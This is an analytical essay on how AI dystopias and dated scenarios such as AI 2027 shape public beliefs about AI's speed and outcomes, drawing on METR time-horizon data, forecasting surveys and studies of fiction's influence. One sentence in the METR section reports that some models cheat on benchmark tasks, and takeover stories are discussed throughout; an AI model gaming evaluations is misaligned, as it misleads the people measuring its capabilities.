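# How dystopian stories about AI shape public beliefs about its speed and its outcomes

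## AI dystopias and the argument for telling them

Dystopian narratives about artificial intelligence (AI) are stories and essays that present a bad future caused by AI as a connected sequence of events. In some, machines kill or enslave people; in others, AI takes people's jobs and the economy collapses as a result. Novelists, playwrights and film-makers have told such stories for more than a century. In recent years, AI researchers and financial analysts have begun to write them too, often giving dates for the events.

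Stories about AI matter to public opinion because most people have few other sources of information about its future. The public has limited knowledge of the technology itself, according to *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018), a report that the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, produced with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge. People therefore tend to base their expectations on the applications they have used and the stories they have heard about the future. Someone who drafts letters with a chatbot knows something about that chatbot, but knows roughly what other people have imagined about the next ten years of AI.

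John Stuart Mill used the word "dystopia" in a speech to Parliament in 1868, according to the SF Encyclopedia's *Dystopias*. *Theses on Dystopia* reproduces a definition by the scholar Lyman Tower Sargent, which mainly requires that the author describe a non-existent society in considerable detail and intend readers of the time to see it as considerably worse than their own. The requirement for detail excludes a bare claim such as "AI could cause human extinction", which has no plot. The requirement about intention is more problematic, because an audience can interpret a text quite differently from how its author meant it.

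### What the author asks the audience to believe

An AI dystopia can be entertainment, a warning, a thought experiment or a forecast. *The Terminator* (1984), in which a humanlike killing machine sent by a computer network hunts a waitress through Los Angeles, is entertainment. People can make or watch such a film without believing that its events could happen.

For a dystopian story to work as a warning, readers must accept that society is heading towards something like the future it shows and could still change course, but they need not find the details likely. E. M. Forster's short story "The Machine Stops" (1909) shows people who depend on a world-spanning machine for everything, and worship it, until it breaks down. The SF Encyclopedia describes dystopian images in general as "urgent propaganda for a change in direction", and treats Forster's story as perhaps the first about a dystopia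 caused by technological sophistication.

In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximiser thought experiment, an enormously capable machine whose only goal is to make paperclips turns the whole Earth into paperclips. Bostrom used the scenario, which he did not expect to happen, to isolate the question of what a highly capable machine would do in pursuit of a badly chosen goal.

Forecasters claim that events may really unfold roughly as they describe. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) tells a story of rapid AI progress with two alternative endings, and its stated goal is "predictive accuracy". Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who led the work, told the writer Jasmine Sun in an interview (jasmi.news, *forecasts vs. fiction*) that most fiction sets out to entertain or to prove a point, whereas he was trying to guess what would happen. He also called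 most fiction dangerous to learn from, because its writers are not trying to represent reality correctly.

Forecasts and fiction about AI can overlap. Kokotajlo's group had the blogger Scott Alexander rewrite its forecast, *AI 2027*, several times to make it more engaging, and Inference Magazine's review recommends reading it both as a forecast and as speculative fiction.

A harder case is *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, an essay published in February 2026 by Citrini Research, a small investment research firm. It takes the form of a memo from June 2028 that looks back on an economic collapse caused by AI. In the preface, the firm calls it "a scenario, not a prediction", which makes it a thought experiment, but also hopes it will leave readers better prepared for unlikely disasters, as a warning would. Some investors seem to have treated it as a forecast. In *When Extraterrestrials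 Attacked the Stock Market*, the economist Paul Krugman wrote that the essay may have contributed to a sharp fall in share prices the following Monday, though he added that it is always hard to know why markets move on a given day. If he is right, the disclaimer did little to stop people from acting on the story.

### From *Frankenstein* to the dated scenario

People imagined intelligent machines long before they feared them. The golden attendants in Homer's *Iliad* are loyal servants. The stories had become darker by the late Middle Ages, when scholars such as Roger Bacon were rumoured to have built a bronze head that could answer any question. Those tales end with mishaps and the destruction of the head. Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) set the pattern that later writers kept returning to, in which the creature turns on its maker, though her creature is flesh rather than machinery.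 Isaac Asimov named the resulting fear the "Frankenstein complex". In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", artificial workers rebel against their masters and destroy them. *The Terminator* retells that rebellion with a computer network in command. In *The Matrix* (1999), the machines have already won and keep humanity in a simulated world that most people take for real.

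Over the same period, the purpose of dystopias changed. Early writers mostly used them to attack a particular political programme, such as socialism, capitalism or fascism, which implied that readers could avoid the outcome by rejecting the programme. The SF Encyclopedia argues that British and American society lost faith in a better future after the Second World War, and that the dystopian image became "an actual pattern of expectation" more than a warning. The entry adds that the gloomy novels of the 1960s justified the pessimism of the time but did not cause it. This is a literary historian's judgement and hard to prove, but it suggests that where public fear and frightening films appear together, the fear may have come first.

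The scenarios of 2025 and 2026 differ from the films mainly in where they start. *AI 2027* begins in the reader's present, extends measured trends, and proceeds period by period until the world is unrecognisable. It also uses newer terms than the films do. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that could do more or less any intellectual work a person can, although researchers disagree about the exact threshold. Superintelligence is AI that far surpasses the best human minds at practically all such work. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. In *AI 2027*, AI systems go from doing most of a research engineer's job to outperforming all humans at all tasks within a single year, so the reader meets all three ideas in quick succession, with dates attached.

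### What the Royal Society found, and what it feared

The Royal Society's report came out of four workshops that brought together more than 150 experts between May 2017 and May 2018. They looked at the English-speaking West, especially the United Kingdom, and kept finding the same few features.

Fictional AI usually has a body, and usually a human one. It tends to be either a muscular, aggressive man like the Terminator or a conventionally beautiful woman like Ava in *Ex Machina* (2014). The stories also tend to be extreme, and an analysis presented at the workshops sorts them into four hopes and four matching fears. People hope that AI will cure disease and ageing, but fear losing their humanity. They hope to be freed from work, but fear becoming obsolete. They hope that AI will gratify their desires, including the desire for companionship, and fear that it will cut them off from one another.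 They also hope for powerful new means of defence, but fear that the machines will enslave or destroy them. Very often, a story turns from hope to fear when people lose control of the AI. One researcher searched the subtitles of over 100,000 films and found that control, or the loss of it, is a recurring theme in those about AI.

The experts gave practical reasons why fictional AI is so often humanoid and dangerous. Films use human actors, and stories need conflict because a world in which nothing goes wrong is dull to read about. Money also plays a part. Lana Wachowski, who co-directed *The Matrix*, complained that studios approve new films based on the success of old ones. British newspapers then routinely refer to the Terminator when they write about AI safety. Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI and other large-scale dangers, said in Scientific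 American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* that in the institute's early days, every article about its work on AI risk "had a Terminator in it". Such portrayals are not inevitable, however. In Japan, the best-known intelligent machine is Doraemon, a friendly blue robot cat.

The Royal Society feared that such stories would do harm by inflating both hopes and fears. Inflated hopes could feed a bubble, and the public would lose confidence when it burst. Inflated fears could lead people to give up useful technology and governments to regulate too heavily or regulate the wrong thing. Above all, stories about humanoid robots could draw attention away from problems that AI was already causing, such as biased decisions and the loss of privacy, which are harder to turn into a gripping story.

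Some of the report's participants who knew the history of nuclear power thought fear had been partly helpful there, because it pushed engineers to build safety into their working culture. So although the report criticizes frightening stories, it also lists among its lessons for AI that narratives of extreme fear can have beneficial outcomes.

These findings are the considered opinions of workshop participants, and the Royal Society itself wrote that they were not a systematic review of the research. They also date from 2018, when the report could say that human-like AI "may take decades or centuries", if it was possible at all. *AI 2027* later pointed out that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. Those executives may be wrong, and they have products to sell. But whether a story exaggerates depends on what it is compared with, and expert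 opinion has changed a lot since the workshops.

### The argument for telling them

People who defend dystopian narratives about AI seldom set out their reasoning in full. Put together from what several of them have said, it runs like this:

1. The public misjudges how fast AI is moving, or how widely the outcomes could differ.
2. Dystopian narratives correct the misjudgement.
3. People with corrected beliefs pay more attention to AI.
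4. Their attention leads to action and not to resignation.

The first step contains two separate claims. Kokotajlo presses the one about pace. Many people at AI companies expect something like *AI 2027*, he told Sun, but they are too busy making it happen to write about it, so that what insiders believe reaches everyone else slowly. Javorsky's remark that "You can't mitigate risks that you can't imagine" concerns the range of outcomes instead. Somebody could be well informed about the speed of AI progress and still have only one picture of where it ends. (Javorsky wants hopeful stories for the same reason, so her point supports imagination in general and not dystopias in particular.)

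The second step of the argument requires a story to bring people's beliefs closer to the truth. Researchers can measure whether a story changes beliefs with a survey experiment, which shows randomly chosen groups different texts and compares their answers. But nobody can yet tell whether changed beliefs about the future are more accurate. Kokotajlo grants that his exact scenario is extremely unlikely to come true, and claims only that events will broadly resemble it. He also has a low opinion of fiction, so on his view the argument might hold for careful forecasts but fail for Hollywood films, which reach far more people.

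The novelist David Brin, writing about dystopias in general, gives the fullest statement of the last two steps. George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* alarmed millions of readers, who then resolved to resist anything like Big Brother, so Orwell may have helped prevent his own scenario. In *The Self-Preventing Prophecy* (1999), Brin called such books self-preventing prophecies. In a second essay, *Our Favorite Cliché*, he argued that a chilling story leads people to think hard about one particular way of failing and to spend at least some effort, over a lifetime, on preventing it. He offers examples but no measurements, and it is hard to see how one would measure a disaster that did not happen.

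Kokotajlo also hopes that the more people think about the dangers of AI, the more they will steer away from them. But it keeps him up at night "a bit" that AI companies might use his scenario to raise money and to justify cutting corners on safety.

### The rival argument

Critics of the genre start from nearly the same place and reach the opposite conclusion:

1. The public knows little about AI and takes much of its picture from stories.
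2. Dystopian narratives distort the picture, because storytellers choose what grips an audience over what is likely.
3. The distorted picture frightens people and draws their attention to the wrong dangers.
4. Frightened people become passive.

The Royal Society's report contains most of the first three steps. The historian Jill Lepore argues the fourth most sharply, in a 2017 essay on dystopian fiction excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Jill Lepore on dystopia*. She wrote that dystopia was once a fiction of resistance but "it's become a fiction of submission", which offers no vision of a better future and doesn't encourage anyone to make one. Lepore was not writing about AI, and she was describing what the books encourage, not what readers did afterward. But if such fiction does make readers submissive, a story could describe the danger accurately and still convince people that nothing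 they do will change the outcome.

The two sides disagree about accuracy at the second step and about human nature at the fourth, and someone can take a different side on each. A critic might think *AI 2027* is badly wrong and still expect it to get people organised. Both arguments assume that the stories change minds. But the stories may change very little, and people may worry about AI because of what happens at work and in the news.

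## What it means to know how fast AI is moving

The argument for dystopian narratives begins with the claim that the public misjudges how fast AI is moving. To check it, one first has to decide what a person would need to know in order to judge the pace correctly. Pollsters and forecasters ask about at least four different things:

1. what AI systems can do now
2. how quickly they are improving
3. when they will reach some milestone, such as AGI
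4. whether they are improving too fast

Someone can be right about one of these and wrong about another. A programmer who started using AI last week may know what it can do today but not how much worse it was a year ago. Someone who has followed every new model may still have no date in mind for AGI because she doubts the trend will last.

People can answer the question about "too fast" without knowing anything about the other three, because it is about what they want. For example, a retired teacher might be angry about the fake videos her grandchildren send her. She may never have used a chatbot, not know whether this year's systems are better than last year's, and have no date in mind for any future advance. She can still sincerely tell a pollster that AI is advancing too quickly. YouGov (2026) found that 65% of Americans thought so, and that figure may include many people like her. An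 engineer at an AI company could know far more than she does and think the pace is about right.

People do not need to feel well informed about AI to have strong feelings about it. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll from March 2026, found that 19% of American adults said they knew hardly anything about AI. Of that group, 70% were very or somewhat concerned about it, compared with 79% of those who said they knew a great deal.

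### METR's time horizon

Checking the public's beliefs about AI's speed also requires a measure of its actual speed. The best-known measure comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Zhengdong Wang, a Google DeepMind engineer quoted in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, called METR's benchmark "many people's first introduction to the case that AI will be a big deal".

METR measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It then runs an AI model six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time the task takes a person. The chance falls as tasks get longer, and the task length at which it reaches 50% is the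 model's 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is shorter because the model has to succeed more often.

The two hours in a two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long an AI system can work alone. The system usually finishes such tasks several times faster than a person would. Its chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for a capable newcomer to the project, and someone who already knew the code would often be quicker.

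*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) reported that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that growth might have sped up since 2024. In January 2026, METR published new estimates from a larger set of tasks. The doubling time was similar over the whole period, at 196 days, but it was 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Over two years, the horizon would grow about 13-fold if it doubled every 196 days, but about 300-fold if it doubled every 89 days.

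The measurements are also least certain for the most capable models. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. Only 31 of its 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of those and estimated the rest. When a model completes nearly all the tasks, METR cannot tell how much harder a task it could have managed. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Some models also cheat on the tasks, and METR (2026) found that its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated those attempts.

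The estimated rate of improvement seems more reliable than the individual time horizons. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error as large as the differences between individual testers would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. He also could not rule out that METR had used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, which might change the doubling time too.

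METR has since tried longer and more open-ended tasks, and published the results in November 2026 in a post titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, says that some abilities were still improving exponentially but that models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful.

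### A second index, and signs of acceleration

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines results on many benchmarks into one score for each model. Epoch AI estimates that the best models have gained 14 points a year since late 2024, while OpenAI's internal version of the index shows 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Points on the index are hard to interpret on their own, but the technologist and novelist Ramez Naam gives a rule of thumb in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that five points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months, almost exactly METR's own figure for models since 2023. This agreement is weaker evidence than it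 looks, because the rule comes from models that METR had already measured.

Progress may recently have sped up further, at least at Anthropic. METR examined the company's internal data from August to October 2026. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in the company's own research, and was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, find instead that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the speed-up. Outsiders cannot easily settle the matter because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative,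 according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

### The sceptics' reading

Naam accepts that the benchmark scores are rising exponentially, but denies that they reflect how well AI does real work. OpenAI and Google have published data on how often AI agents succeed at tasks their own staff give them. From this data, he calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time at tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The benchmarks imply horizons 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. He adds that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than either METR's trend or the scenario in *AI 2027* would imply, so the gap is widening.

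METR would agree with some of this. It warns that its tasks are much "cleaner" than most paid work because each is self-contained, comes with clear instructions, and has a result that a computer can score. It also found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks. METR had expected its times to differ from those of experts who know a project well, but according to Naam, it expected a difference of no more than tenfold.

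The same OpenAI data look more impressive at a lower standard of reliability. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. So AI could fail one in five quarter-hour tasks and still complete nearly half of the two-to-four-hour tasks. Success on real work seems to depend less on the length of a task than on the kind of work. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring model training, but at 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run models.

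Naam makes a good case that benchmark horizons exaggerate what AI can reliably do at work. His claim about the trend is less certain because it covers only a few months, and OpenAI cautions that its staff may have given the agents different work as the models improved. The figures would understate progress if staff handed over harder jobs, and exaggerate it if they learned to avoid jobs the agents did badly.

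People who think AI is improving slowly are therefore wrong about well-defined software tasks. Nobody has good enough measurements to say how wrong they are about the less clearly defined work that most people do.

### What the public believes about the pace

In a Quinnipiac University telephone poll of 1,397 American adults, 51% said AI was developing faster than they had expected, 38% said about as fast, and 8% said not as fast. The share who said faster hardly varied with education, at 53% of people with a four-year college degree and 50% of those without one. It was higher among women (56%) than men (45%).

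This question measures surprise, which is different from all four kinds of knowledge listed above. Quinnipiac did not ask what people had originally expected. People might answer "about as fast" because they expected a revolution and think one is happening, or because they expected little change and have noticed little. By their own account, around half of Americans had underestimated AI, but they may have corrected their expectations since.

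The best evidence on beliefs about the future comes from Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports how AI experts, superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of prediction) and members of the general public answered the same questions in April and May 2026. One question asked for the longest 80% time horizon that any model would achieve by the end of 2026. The longest achieved when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public.

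On this question, the public's forecast was only slightly behind the experts', and everyone seems to have been too cautious. Three days before the survey closed, METR published an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, so the public's forecast for the whole year was already too low in May. In the version of METR's chart that Naam used in November, the same model is at about four hours, above all three median forecasts.

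The groups disagreed much more about what would happen after 2026. They were asked when a model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median answer was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public.

Dates like these mean little without a specified milestone. The same panel's median year for AGI was 2050, assuming it arrives this century. The Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional at nearly all the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. Because this definition is demanding, an expert can expect AI to do a day's programming by 2030 and still place AGI twenty years later.

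The public also changed its mind less than superforecasters and experts did. In the summer of 2025, the institute asked how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a scale where 7 is the technology of a decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is the technology of a century, such as electricity. When it repeated the question nine months later, the average answer had risen by 0.39 among superforecasters and 0.20 among experts, but by only 0.07 among the public, from 7.18 to 7.25. Quinnipiac telephoned different people, but if about half the public was surprised by the speed of AI, the surprise does not seem to have raised its expectations much.

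### Would exponential growth bias explain it?

One possible reason for the public's late dates is exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate how fast something grows when it keeps multiplying. Psychologists have studied it since the 1970s by showing people a series of numbers that grows exponentially and asking them to continue it. The guesses tend to be much too low.

Suppose AI has a time horizon of one hour today, up from half an hour four months ago. If the horizon keeps doubling every four months, it will be 2^(*t*/4) hours after *t* months. Someone with a strong form of the bias sees that the horizon just grew by half an hour and expects it to grow by another half-hour every four months.

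| Months from now | Doubling every four months | Adding half an hour every four months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 4 | 2 hours | 1.5 hours |
| 8 | 4 hours | 2 hours |
| 12 | 8 hours | 2.5 hours |
| 24 | 64 hours | 4 hours |

The two forecasts differ by only half an hour after four months, which is easy to overlook, but after two years one is sixteen times the other. Both begin with the same two measurements, so the person who adds knows about the present and recent progress, and is mistaken only in how to extend them.

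The Forecasting Research Institute's survey fits this pattern only in part, because the bias alone cannot produce a date as late as 2037. As the pattern predicts, the public nearly agreed with the experts about the next eight months but gave a date years later than theirs on the longer question. The public's median forecast for 2026 implied a rise from 1.5 hours to 3 in about eight months. Adding another 1.5 hours every eight months would give eight hours in the spring of 2029. Continued doubling would get there during 2027, whether the horizon doubled every four months or every seven.

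So the typical member of the public expects much slower progress than even a straight line would give, though the comparison is rough because the median person on one question need not be the median person on the other. Some people may expect AI to run into an obstacle. Others may doubt that it will ever be reliable on long tasks, or may have answered the two questions without considering them together. The experts' median for eight hours is 2030, but a straight line through their own forecast for 2026 would reach eight hours in the second half of 2028. A failure to understand doubling is unlikely to explain this gap, since the experts are AI researchers.

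Professional forecasters have also underestimated AI progress. In January 2026, Cotra used METR's doubling times to forecast a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, after the estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, she thought her forecast was much too conservative. She had understood exponential growth, but she was unsure whether the faster recent doubling would continue and had adjusted her forecast only part of the way towards it.

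Epoch AI pointed to a different cause when it reviewed forecasts of AI progress in 2025. The median forecasts were mostly close, but the one for Cybench, a benchmark of cybersecurity skills, was 20 percentage points too low. Based on the reasons a few dozen forecasters gave, Epoch AI's reviewer guessed that many of them had relied on a feeling that the test was hard instead of extending the existing trend.

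The survey data therefore suggest, at most, that exponential growth bias affects what the public believes about AI. To show that it does, researchers would have to give people METR's past figures, ask them to continue the series assuming the trend holds, and separately ask whether they expect it to hold. People who continue the series incorrectly have trouble with the arithmetic, while those who continue it correctly and still say 2037 doubt the trend.

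A dated scenario like *AI 2027* should help people who struggle to calculate repeated doublings more than people who think progress will stall, because it lets readers see the doublings accumulate. Someone who expects a stall needs a reason to believe that progress will continue, and a story can easily assume that it will without giving one.

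## What films and novels lead people to imagine and to expect

Films about AI are familiar to most people, unlike scenarios that put dates on AI progress, such as *AI 2027*. In a 2016 CBS News survey, only 19% of respondents said they had seen none of several films about AI, such as *The Terminator* and *I, Robot* (cited in Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021, *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic*).

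A film can affect what people imagine without affecting what they expect to happen. Most people could describe a vampire in some detail but do not expect to meet one. People can also expect something they cannot picture. An accountant may be sure that AI will do most of her firm's work in ten years but be unable to imagine what she will do all day.

Fiction probably changes what people imagine more easily than what they expect, because a viewer can remember a story without believing it. To change her expectations, she also has to decide that the story is a good guide to the future, and she knows that the film-makers wanted to sell tickets. Among the arguments for dystopian narratives, Javorsky's point about unimagined risks only requires stories to widen the imagination, while Kokotajlo wants readers to think that something like his scenario will happen.

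### Sixty students in Budapest

In *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) studied what people imagine about AI separately from what they expect. They interviewed 60 students aged 19 to 23 at universities in Budapest, half between October 2021 and April 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and half between October 2024 and February 2025. None studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics or worked in IT, and only 15 said they liked science fiction. Interviewers asked each student to imagine a very bad future involving AI and robots, and a very good one, without worrying about how likely either was. In a separate part of the interview, they asked what the student thought would happen.

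Students easily imagined bad futures. One described a world in flames and a civil war between humans and robots, with the machines ruling as dictators and the surviving humans living in smaller civilisations. He added that this was probably from a film whose title he didn't know. Many students thought first of *The Terminator*. About a third of them sometimes just named a film and assumed the interviewer would know the rest, like the student whose entire answer was "Like the Matrix!"

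Most students found good futures much harder to describe. The most common theme by far was that life would be easier. One student said that healthcare and education would be much better and that every country would be safer. Others talked about robots that wash dishes or houses that obey spoken commands. Some gave detailed answers, often by extending what AI could already do, but the futures they described tended to look a lot like the present with fewer chores. Across the 60 interviews, students mentioned only a few hopeful examples from science fiction. A few students borrowed from the pleasant opening scenes of films, before things go wrong.

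Vicsek and Pinter call this difference the "AI futures imagination gap". They argue that the students were willing to imagine a better world but lacked stories to build it from, and a few students asked for more hopeful ones. As a remedy, the researchers suggest backcasting, in which a group agrees on a future it wants and then works backwards to find the steps to get there.

The students largely agreed with this explanation. More than half said the bad future was easier to talk about, and they generally said this was because films and other sources contain more bad futures than good ones. But disasters may be easier to describe than good societies. Screenwriters would then favor disasters for the same reason, and films need not have caused the gap. Interviewers could check this by asking about a technology that rarely appears in films, such as new types of battery. If people still found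 the bad future easier to talk about, films would be a less convincing explanation.

Of the 60 students, 50 brought up science fiction without being asked. Eight said it had not influenced them, but seven of those eight were among the students who had brought it up. Some had picked up the plots from jokes online or from other people. One said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." These numbers show that most of these students used science fiction to talk about AI. They are weaker evidence that it affects what people believe, since a student can also mention *The Terminator* as an example of something that will never happen.

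Most of the students doubted that the future would look as it does in the films. Two thought science fiction highly realistic and six thought it entirely unrealistic. Students typically thought that the films start from a real problem and exaggerate it wildly, so a milder version might come true. They generally placed the very bad futures 100 to 200 years away and considered them improbable even then. Modest futures with helpful household robots seemed more achievable to them, but they had struggled to describe these after describing the bad futures at length.

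A few students found the films' portrayals of AI so unfairly negative that they came to view AI more favourably. Vicsek and Pinter call this a boomerang effect.

The second group of students relied less on films and more on their own use of ChatGPT, image generators and similar tools. They talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair automated decisions. Students in the first group had often assumed that AI would not produce real art for the foreseeable future, if ever. That assumption had largely disappeared in the second group, and some students worried that AI was already taking over creative work. Some students thought the fluency of chatbots made the films more believable, while others thought it showed how exaggerated the films were. Other things also changed between the two rounds of interviews, including the news, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of using AI.

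Sixty students in one city do not represent the public, or even Hungarian students. Vicsek and Pinter note that young and educated people may be less afraid of AI than others, and that they have probably seen more dystopias than older people. The choice of country may matter less, since Hollywood dominates science fiction in Hungary and no student mentioned a Hungarian story. The wording of the questions may have mattered more, because the interviewers asked about AI and robots together, which encourages people to think of robot films. Asking only about chatbots might have led more students to talk about cheating in exams.

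### A familiar danger a century away

The students accepted that machines might one day take over, but thought this was 100 to 200 years away. Vicsek and Pinter call this temporal distancing, which means treating a feared future as possible but too far away to matter now. They cite work on psychological distance which suggests that people are less motivated to act against threats that seem remote. A vivid film could therefore make a danger familiar to viewers who still don't expect it in their lifetimes.

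Knowing how fast AI is improving doesn't necessarily lead people to expect a machine takeover sooner. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the public's median date for AI that reliably does a full day's programming was 2037. Someone could agree with that date and still expect a takeover around 2200. Her beliefs are consistent if she thinks a takeover requires something other than capable AI, such as a machine that comes to hate people. But if very capable AI would be dangerous in itself, the danger would arrive much sooner than she thinks. A film that begins after the catastrophe, as *The Matrix* does, doesn't help her decide between these views, because it leaves out how the machines came to be in charge.

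The figure of 100 to 200 years calls for some caution. Part of each interview concerned the next 50 to 100 years, which may have led students to think in centuries, although their answers went beyond that range. "In 200 years" can also be a polite way of saying "never". And the interviews do not show that the films caused students to place a robot uprising in the distant future. Students who had never heard of the Terminator might have done the same, or not expected an uprising at all.

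Other research suggests that stories can have the opposite effect. *The As-If Machine* (2026) reports experiments in which people used an AI system to co-write personalised stories about distant policy risks. The risks then felt closer to them than to people in the comparison groups, one of which received a ready-made vignette instead. Even participants who disliked AI showed this effect.

Feeling closer to a risk did not reliably change people's attitudes, though. In the first experiment, the estimated effects on attitudes ranged from 0.03 to 0.25 standard deviations, depending on the comparison group and on whether participants liked AI, and all were compatible with no effect. In the second, they ranged from 0.42 to 0.76 and were clearly above zero. The results are also weak evidence about the effects of films, because film audiences all see the same plot and don't help to write it.

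Vicsek and Pinter suspect that familiar films could do further damage by leading people to dismiss serious warnings about AI because they resemble a film's plot. This would be a problem for anyone trying to warn the public about superintelligence, since it is hard to describe machines escaping human control without reminding people of *The Terminator*. But the researchers present this effect as an implication of their findings, and testing it would require comparing how people respond to the same danger with and without the reminder.

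### How fiction might change beliefs

In the simplest account of how fiction influences people, viewers see dangerous robots on screen and become more afraid of robots. Cultivation theory, which the communication researcher George Gerbner and his colleagues developed in the 1970s, describes a slower process. People who watch a lot of television come to see the world as television portrays it. Someone who watches crime dramas every night may overestimate how common murder is, although no single episode convinced her. Decades of hostile machines on screen might likewise make AI seem dangerous.

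A third account focuses on transportation, the psychologists' term for how deeply a person is absorbed in a story. Someone absorbed in a plot is not looking for flaws in its assumptions. She might reject the claim "governments will lose control of their weapons" in a newspaper column but accept it without noticing in a thriller, because she wants to know whether the hero survives.

In a passage quoted in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Tom Clancy Novels Shaped American Foreign Policy* (2018), the political scientists J. Furman Daniel and Paul Musgrave argue that people use fictional material to build "synthetic experiences", which then affect how they understand the real world. They reject the idea that audiences throw away the fiction and keep the facts. A reader of Tom Clancy's thrillers, for example, may feel he knows what being aboard a submarine is like, though he has never been near one.

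According to Vicsek and Pinter, the British researcher Jenny Kitzinger found in research on biotechnology in the UK that most people did not take science fiction films as a simple guide to what would happen. In earlier focus groups on emerging technologies, she and a colleague found that people used fiction mainly as shorthand or illustration, and less as a source of factual beliefs. The Budapest students did much the same when they said "Like the Matrix!" and then explained that it wouldn't happen. Vicsek and Pinter accept this but think Kitzinger's account is incomplete, because people can reject a story as a forecast and still have no other way to imagine the future.

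These accounts lead to different predictions about experiments. If the direct account is right, a brief reminder of a frightening film might change most people's answers. On the cultivation account, one more exposure should have little effect, but heavy viewers should differ from light viewers. If absorption matters, a whole story should have more effect than a picture or a phrase. Kitzinger's view suggests small effects on what people expect, with some viewers' expectations shifting in the opposite direction.

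### Killer robots and Skynet

Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts at Amherst, ran an experiment in 2018 on brief reminders and described it on the political science site Good Authority. It concerned autonomous weapons, which can attack without a human making the decision. Campaigners for a ban call these weapons "killer robots", and opponents of the ban accuse the campaigners of using science fiction to scare the public.

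Young and Carpenter surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans and tested whether the term "killer robots" changed their attitudes to autonomous weapons. They also asked people which popular films and series on a list they had seen. Half the sample answered this question before giving their views on the weapons, so that the films would be on their minds, and the other half answered afterwards. Neither the term nor the reminder of the films had a significant effect on the sample as a whole.

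People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, and their opposition was stronger if they had just answered the questions about films. Young and Carpenter describe this effect of question order as strong, but found it only among the most devoted fans. Cultivation theory predicts that heavy viewers differ from everyone else, but people choose their own films, and those who already distrusted military robots might have been drawn to films about them. The effect of question order is better evidence because the order was random, though a result that appears in only one subgroup is more likely to be a fluke.

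Young and Carpenter conclude that activists' language and killer-robot films probably explain little of the public's opposition. They also note that few respondents mentioned science fiction when explaining their fears in their own words, and most gave moral or tactical reasons. But no one watched a film as part of the experiment. Most Americans had probably seen several already, and if those films had made them wary of armed robots years earlier, both halves of the sample would have been equally wary. The experiment is therefore much better evidence about the effect of reminders than about the effect of growing up with *The Terminator*.

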